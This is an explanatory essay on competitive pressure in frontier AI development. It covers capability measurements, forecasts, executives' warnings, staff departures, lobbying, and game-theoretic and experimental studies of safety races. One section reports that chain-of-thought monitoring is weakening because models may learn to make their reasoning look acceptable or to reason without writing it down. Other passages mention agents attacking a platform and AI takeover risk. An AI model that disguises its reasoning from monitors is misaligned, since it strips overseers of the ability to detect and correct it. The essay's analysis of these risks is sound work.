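The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

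The doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) revised its test, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Even the revised test had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. The November version adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on those. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

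AI also does less well on the companies' own work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. At those rates, agents would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap at 80 percent success, which agents reached only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the times of testers who are generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code may need only a tenth as long. Real assignments are also vaguer than test questions.

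METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that spending and other inputs explain much of it.

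Outsiders can't easily settle that disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." A company would do this whether it was protecting its lead or sincerely trying to keep the whole field from speeding up.

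### The forecasts of November 2026

The Anthropic assessment was the main reason the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They use the term for the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

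METR's figures imply that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times faster. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters then used three methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027, extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028, and the full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

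Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the estimate to 75 percent. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the scenario's forecasters, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below half and worries that people are overreacting to one report.

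The forecasts matter for competition even if the predicted progress comes a year or two late. If AI speeds up AI research, a developer with a small lead may be able to widen it, so being ahead is worth more. Mistakes also become more dangerous. Someone who believes the forecasts therefore has more reason both to hurry and to slow down.

### "Progress is outrunning safety work"

The clearest statement of this view by a serving executive is Jakub Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind*, published on OpenAI's website on September 6, 2026. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the industry had shared safety standards.

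Pachocki gave a technical reason. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026), he conceded that the reliability of this monitoring was "progressively diminishing." The reasoning now mixes with conversation that OpenAI has to supervise, and that supervision may teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

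According to *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors, within a few years. He bases this on OpenAI's internal results. He promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but thinks governments and other companies must act too. He wants laws or international agreements to set minimum safety standards that a company must meet before it scales further.

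OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay, and on the day of the essay it published figures showing that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Pachocki also gave what he considered the most convincing reason to continue, which is that people will need advanced AI to defend themselves against other AI. This argument is based on rivalry, and it gets stronger as competitors' models improve.

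Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade is above 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He considered current models low-risk but worried about those that developers may build in the next few years.

Google's leaders describe the same speed with less alarm. Co-founder Sergey Brin said on October 14 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases and that he expected more of this over the next year. Both remarks appear in therandomarchivist's *2027*, a personal blog post.

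OpenAI researchers' documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth accelerated after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the figure measures effort rather than results, which are the subject of Pachocki's complaint.

### "Our rivals won't let us slow down"

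Dario Amodei made this case twice in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain. He expected the commercial race to intensify and make it harder for companies to focus on the danger of AI acting against human wishes. He granted that customers pay for models that are easier to steer, but did not think this would be enough.

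In his later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei puts more of the blame on slow governments. He argues that very powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two, while Congress can take several years to act. He therefore proposes a binding rule for every large developer. A qualified outside body would test each model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It would test for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed. Under such a rule, a careful company would no longer lose customers to a rival that skipped the tests.

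Demis Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that racing was good for progress but might lead some developers to cut corners on safety. In a joint appearance at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he and Amodei both said they would prefer a slower pace. Amodei said he was confident they could work something out if China were not a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given competition as a reason for not making safety commitments alone.

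Altman sounded more enthusiastic about the pressure after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. He wrote on X that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He didn't say which releases or what work, if any, OpenAI would skip, so the post is evidence that competition changes OpenAI's schedule, but not that it reduces testing.

Some advisers have given stronger warnings than the companies they advise. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) with two colleagues shortly before the company launched. They list the AI race as one of four main sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, careless organisations and AI that escapes control. They argue that companies and armies will hand more and more decisions to AI because those that keep people in charge will be slower, even if nobody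 wants the result. Hendrycks takes a salary of one dollar from xAI and owns no shares in it.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, took nearly the opposite view in August 2025. He wrote on X that the leading models had similar abilities and kept overtaking one another, contrary to predictions that one company would pull far ahead. He welcomed this because it stopped any one company from gaining too much power. He was right that the leaders have stayed close together. He also argued that AI was not rapidly improving itself, but METR's estimate for Anthropic now weighs against that.

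The government Sacks advised has openly promoted competition. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with the statement that the United States is competing for global dominance in AI. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the plan as a White House adviser, now works at OpenAI. Some of the pressure executives feel to move fast therefore comes from the government that would have to restrain them.

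### Changes of mind

Altman has changed his position on restraint more than once. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), he wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. That May, he told the US Senate that a government agency should license powerful models. In May 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. On November 30, 2026, he and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, The Next Web reported.

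He may have been responding to events. Chinese developers nearly caught up between his second and third positions. Before his latest one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in August the company slowed the training of some of its most advanced models to improve security. A less generous explanation is that he tells each government what it is ready to hear. He asked for licences when senators of both parties were alarmed about ChatGPT, and opposed them under an administration hostile to regulation. The public record fits both explanations, so his latest view only weakly predicts what he will support in a year.

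In 2025 Anthropic backed laws that mainly required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei says the risks were too unclear at the time to target stricter rules well. He now wants mandatory tests because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

### Staff who left or lost their jobs

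Employees who resign can speak more freely, and some have risked a lot to do so. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let former staff keep their shares. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and promised to do it. Leike then joined Anthropic, so his complaint also helped his next employer.

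Critics have left Anthropic too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team there working on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the AI industry, unlike Leike, who left for a competitor. Parekh (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports in *AI* that Coxon feared companies were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody could control, and thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

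David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken." According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three deny this and say the company put its own interests before safety. Korbak said that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Outsiders haven't seen the messages in question and can't tell who is right. The dismissals may still discourage other staff from speaking,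 which would make their silence weaker evidence that they are satisfied.

People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff, and those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. Former employees also know more about internal decisions than about when AI will escape control. Even current staff can misjudge their company's speed. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount.

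### Are the warnings marketing, or a bid to shut out rivals?

Critics have suspected the companies' motives for years. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Both critics had interests of their own, since Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from strict rules, and Sacks is a technology investor.

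Critics call these warnings marketing because a warning about a product's power also advertises the product. An investor who hears that AI may soon replace researchers may decide to buy shares in the company that makes it. METR's chart has the same effect, even though METR is a nonprofit. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest time horizon, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing in the hope that the curve will keep rising. Anthropic also invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* makes a related complaint about Pachocki, that OpenAI helps lead the race, warns about it, and then offers even more advanced AI as the remedy.

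But the fears predate the products. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Some of the warnings also reveal weaknesses that would hurt sales. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI is losing its ability to monitor its models gives cautious customers, such as banks, a reason not to buy them, and could help OpenAI's opponents in a lawsuit. That makes it much better evidence of sincerity than a general remark that AI will be very powerful. People with little to sell have reached similar conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said in November that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

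Companies could answer the charge by publishing their evidence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, agrees with OpenAI's warnings but says they risk looking like self-interested hype unless the company explains what prompted them, according to Mediafax's *Șeful cercetării OpenAI avertizează*. OpenAI has since published more information about how well its agents do research. Anthropic is more open to Calvin's objection because of its redactions.

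In a reply to Sacks, Amodei addressed the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's best customers. This answers the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but it is less convincing about future rivals. Any company that wants to challenge Anthropic has to train a very large model, so the tests Amodei proposes would apply to it too, and Anthropic, which already earns billions, could more easily afford them.

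The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the theory well. In 2023 *Time* obtained documents showing that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In his essay, Amodei proposes that the government either run the tests itself or authorise and inspect the organisations that do. But under the draft, testers would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it, according to *The Next Web*.

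Both companies privately asked for looser rules, whereas a company trying to keep competitors out would ask for stricter ones. The simpler explanation is that they want some regulation, and credit for supporting it, but as little interference as possible with their own releases. A strict law would also bind their rivals, so a company that privately works to soften it can't blame all of its haste on competition.

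## Why would a race make a careful developer less careful?

A developer can care about safety and still cut its precautions once it has rivals. Formal models explain how by reducing a race to a few quantities and calculating what each competitor would do if it reasoned correctly about the others. In these models, a race to the bottom can happen even when every competitor dreads a disaster. Experiments have only begun to address how strong the effect is among real companies.

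### Precautions that cost speed

Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s. A company that loses a patent race loses money, but the race itself endangers nobody. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the risk that the race causes a disaster. Researchers still use its model as a starting point.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

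- Each team has some skill at building AI, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so every bit of safety costs some speed.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
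- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity.

Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this was roughly true in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team then faces the same decision, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

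Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. If it wins, the outcome is worth s to it, and if a rival wins, the outcome is worth s(1 − e), so winning is better by se. The cut therefore gains the team ε × se/µ. But the team was already going to win with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The team keeps cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and stops when the two are equal:

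se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

With µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of such races end in disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, they take complete precautions and there is no disaster. With five teams, the probability of disaster rises to 0.8 at an enmity of 1 and 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5.

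The two-team race at an enmity of 1 shows how careful teams become less careful. If both take complete precautions, each wins half the time and always succeeds when it wins, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and succeeds in nine out of ten of those wins, so the race is worth about 0.54 to it. The race is then worth only about 0.41 to the other team, which has reason to lower its safety too. They stop when both reach 0.5, where the race is worth only 0.25 to each. A team that went back up to 0.6 by itself would win so much less often that the race would be worth slightly less to it. A rule that held both teams at 0.8 would make the race worth 0.4 to each, so both would vote for it, although either would break it if it could do so unnoticed.

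The remaining quantity, µ, measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, the most skilled team usually wins whatever the others do, so teams gain little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to zero, all teams are about equally good and the least careful one wins, so nobody takes any precautions. Armstrong and his colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, though funders could favour kinds of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

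In the formula, enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. A race among many teams that trust one another can therefore be safer than a race between two that don't. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. The model leaves out the danger that a merged developer might gain too much power, which worries David Sacks and the accelerationists.

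### What the teams know about one another

More information usually makes the race more dangerous. These are the probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

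When all teams know each other's skill, the outcome depends on Δ, the skill gap between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gives up as long as se is no more than Δ, so the leader can keep a safety level of Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3 at an enmity of 1 and 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5. If the two teams are equally skilled, the leader has to drop all precautions.

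When each team knows only its own skill, the weakest teams cut the most corners on safety, because they can hardly win otherwise. As a result, adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger, though it usually increases it. If µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, for example, only low-skill teams take risks. The best of five teams is rarely one of these, so going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

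Today's developers are between the last two columns of the table. They can compare one another's released AI models on public tests, but each knows much more about its own unreleased ones. Since the leading AI models score so close together, the race model implies that whoever is ahead can take few precautions without losing its lead. Nobody can calculate how few, because there is no known way to convert benchmark points into the race model's units of skill.

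### How differences in values enter

In the model, a developer's beliefs about its rivals' aims matter only through its enmity, which depends on how much it values its own success, a rival's success and a disaster. Suppose ten companies each value their own success at 100, a rival's success at 90 and a disaster at 0. Each has an enmity of 0.1. If µ = 1 and no company knows anyone's skill, including its own, all ten could race without any of them cutting precautions.

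To a developer that thinks the alternative is human extinction, almost any rival's success looks good, so fear of extinction lowers enmity. A developer has high enmity if it expects its rival to do something nearly as bad as a disaster, such as setting up a permanent dictatorship. By this measure, Dario Amodei's writing suggests much more enmity towards authoritarian states than towards American competitors.

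Money can also raise enmity. A company that would go bankrupt if a rival won has reason to dislike that outcome, even if the two agree completely on what AI should be used for. Developers with identical values would still race if the winner took most of the profits, and ideological differences add to that pressure.

Distrust of a rival's competence is different from enmity, though founders tend to mix the two. In a two-team race with µ = 1, a developer that feels no enmity but believes its rival will choose a safety level of only 0.5 does best by lowering its own safety from 1 to about 0.83. If its belief is right, it is still much more careful than its rival and now wins more often, so the probability of disaster falls slightly, from 43.8 to 42.6 percent. But if the rival is in fact taking complete precautions, the cut creates an 11 percent risk of disaster where there was none.

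The argument "if we do not build it, someone worse will" can justify a careful developer in cutting corners, not just in entering the race. But cutting corners brings only a small benefit if the developer has judged its rival correctly, and does great harm if it hasn't. The founders who started companies out of distrust had inside knowledge of at least one rival, but they also had an interest in thinking the worst of it.

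Armstrong and his colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but real developers almost certainly differ. The model is easy to solve for two teams with different enmities when µ = 1 and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If one team has an enmity of 1 and the other has none, the tolerant team takes full precautions, which slows it down. The hostile team can then beat it without cutting its own precautions much, so it chooses a safety level of about 0.82, where 1 is full precautions. The probability of disaster is 12 percent, compared with 50 percent if both teams were hostile and zero if both had an enmity of 0.5. The tolerant team makes the race much safer than one between two hostile teams, but it loses two times out of three.

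### What the model leaves out

Each team in the model chooses only once, but real developers decide again with every new AI system, after seeing what their rivals did. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let rivals observe and respond to each other over time, and find that some of them can then hold back out of self-interest.

The model also has a single winner, who takes everything. Leads in AI have been short so far, and a developer that expects another chance has less reason to take risks to win this time. If AI soon speeds up its own development, though, one lead could become permanent, which would make the winner-take-all assumption more realistic.

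In the model, every precaution slows a team down and nobody rewards it. In practice customers reward some precautions, so the model overstates how much a race discourages the ones they notice. It is more accurate for tests for rare catastrophic behaviour, which customers can't see.

The race model also understates the risk because it includes only disasters caused by the winner. A developer in fourth place can lose control of an AI system or release one that helps someone make a weapon.

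The model has no government either, though later researchers have used it to study policies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts it to a proposal that developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. This should weaken the race, because a company that must give away much of its profits has less to gain from beating a rival.

### Racing at an expected loss

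The teams in *Racing to the precipice* always prefer a finished race to no race, because they value a disaster at 0 and no outcome has a lower value. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask whether firms would race even if they expected racing to leave them worse off. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom.

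In the model, even if the industry's total resources stay the same, dividing them among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for each firm, but the firms race anyway.

A race can make it rational for a careful firm to build AGI that it would rather nobody built. Suppose that a safe AGI would be worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe would cost every firm 200, and that any firm's AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. The expected value of building AGI is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival builds it, the firm bears the same risk without the chance of profit, and its expected value falls to −0.4 × 200 = −80. The firm is therefore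 better off quitting only if all its rivals quit too.

When asked why firms would race in this position, Wioletta Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing," according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a separate model. In this model, a firm faces the same danger whether it races or quits, so the danger doesn't affect its choice, and increasing it doesn't stop the race. The paper also cites an economic argument that people become more impatient as the risk of extinction grows, and then invest less in reducing it.

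In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that believes the race is dangerous keeps racing but wants common rules, because they would let it spend more on safety without falling behind. The same motive could explain why AI executives publicly warn about the race and call for regulation while still competing, so they need not be hypocritical or unusually public-spirited. This explanation fits less well with OpenAI's and Anthropic's private lobbying for looser rules, unless they feared that regulators would write the rules badly or apply them unevenly.

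In this model, a single firm can also help by convincing others that it will go slowly and spend more on safety. Its rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. The same mechanism calmed the hostile team in the two-team example.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers can do safety work alongside everything else, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small market. The economists also see some merit in a cautious, publicly funded developer, which might reach AGI first and would encourage private ones to be more careful. These conclusions depend heavily on whether today's handful of leading companies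 is above or below the critical number, which in turn depends on how much they would gain from AGI and how likely it is to go wrong.

### Is it the prize or the shared danger?

In these models, a developer hurries because it wants the reward for being first and because it bears only part of the danger its haste creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much each reason contributes, measuring danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur given that none has occurred yet.

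In Gan's model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. In the main scenario, they race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. All three labs would be better off under the rule, but Gan's calculation doesn't include the effects on customers or anyone else.

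At the racing pace, one month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. If the only causes of haste were ordinary impatience and the fact that each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, a lab would refuse a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. The labs refuse delays that would reduce it by much more, so Gan concludes that the prize must account for most of their haste. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but the prize's share depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the prize explains 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75.

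These percentages are much less solid than they look. Gan assumed how fast the labs race, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that speed. The prize therefore in effect accounts for whatever the other causes leave unexplained. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which based them on judgment. If the journey takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed speed. In the model, the labs also can't change how much they spend on safety research, so they can be careless only by going too fast.

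The result is still useful for thinking about values because it shows that labs can race without any difference in values. Gan's labs all want the same commercial prize and fear the same catastrophe, yet they race. Adding labs makes each one race harder, as long as the total danger at a given level of effort stays the same. Persuading rival developers to respect one another's ideals wouldn't reduce this kind of racing. Publishing discoveries would help more, because if every lab shared its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace, though actual open releases come late and leave a lot out.

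### People in the game

All these predictions assume that people respond to incentives as the equations describe. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, matched them in anonymous pairs and told each to act for a company in a technological race.

In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out everything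 they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe get about 61 each on average when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent. In the two riskier groups, players do far better if both choose Safe. But against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player who makes it can expect about 99 points.

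The researchers had published two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the rates were 56.4 and 55.8 percent, an insignificant difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often people played Unsafe, but it did not. The main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

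At a maximum risk of 10 percent, people played Unsafe more often, in 64 percent of rounds. This is limited evidence, because the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group facing a maximum risk of 60 percent. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

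In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For someone who had just played Safe in a level race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. We would expect this pattern in a race to the bottom, where each side matches the other's last cut in safety. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and unplanned analyses are more likely to turn up patterns by chance.

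But two reckless people who are paired together will also seem to be copying each other. The researchers' planned analysis allowed for this by giving each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe. The odds were then only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. So some of the apparent copying may reflect who was paired with whom.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out people's first moves. But among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The idea has more support from earlier contest experiments that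 Fernández Domingos and Han review, in which people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward.

The researchers also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its standard settings, the model overestimated how much people would respond to risk. It predicted Unsafe play in 99, 98 and 2 percent of rounds at maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. Participants played Unsafe less often than predicted at low risk and much more often at high risk. The model matched their behavior only after the researchers assumed that people choose among strategies with a great deal of randomness.

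### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, a larger team that included both researchers put AI systems in the players' seats. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play against copies of themselves and compared them with the human participants over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
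| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

The two OpenAI models differ by 37 points although the same company trained both, so the results should not be read as a ranking of the companies' own caution. The wording of the instructions had a larger effect. Describing the player's executive as risk-seeking rather than risk-averse raised the models' rate of Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 points. In people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference.

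The models' play also varied less than people's. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the human players, but it responded much less to its opponent's last move. Some models responded more to the level of risk than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

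The researchers doubt that language models always understand what they are playing. In a detailed test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Replacing the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with arbitrary letters and changing the background story could shift its choices by as much as 34 points, although the game was the same. Newer and larger models may well do better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understands the race.

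Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of rounds respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither rate rose steadily as players were added. This is a weak test of the prediction that more competitors mean less caution, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk and number of players had only ten races.

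### What a laboratory game can show about firms

A game can show whether a mechanism works on people, because the experimenter can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Neither experiment varied competition itself. Every human participant had a rival and a prize to win, so nobody knows how often the same people would have played Unsafe alone, or with a prize for everyone who finished. The results show that people in a race often take risks that hurt them both, but not that the race is the cause.

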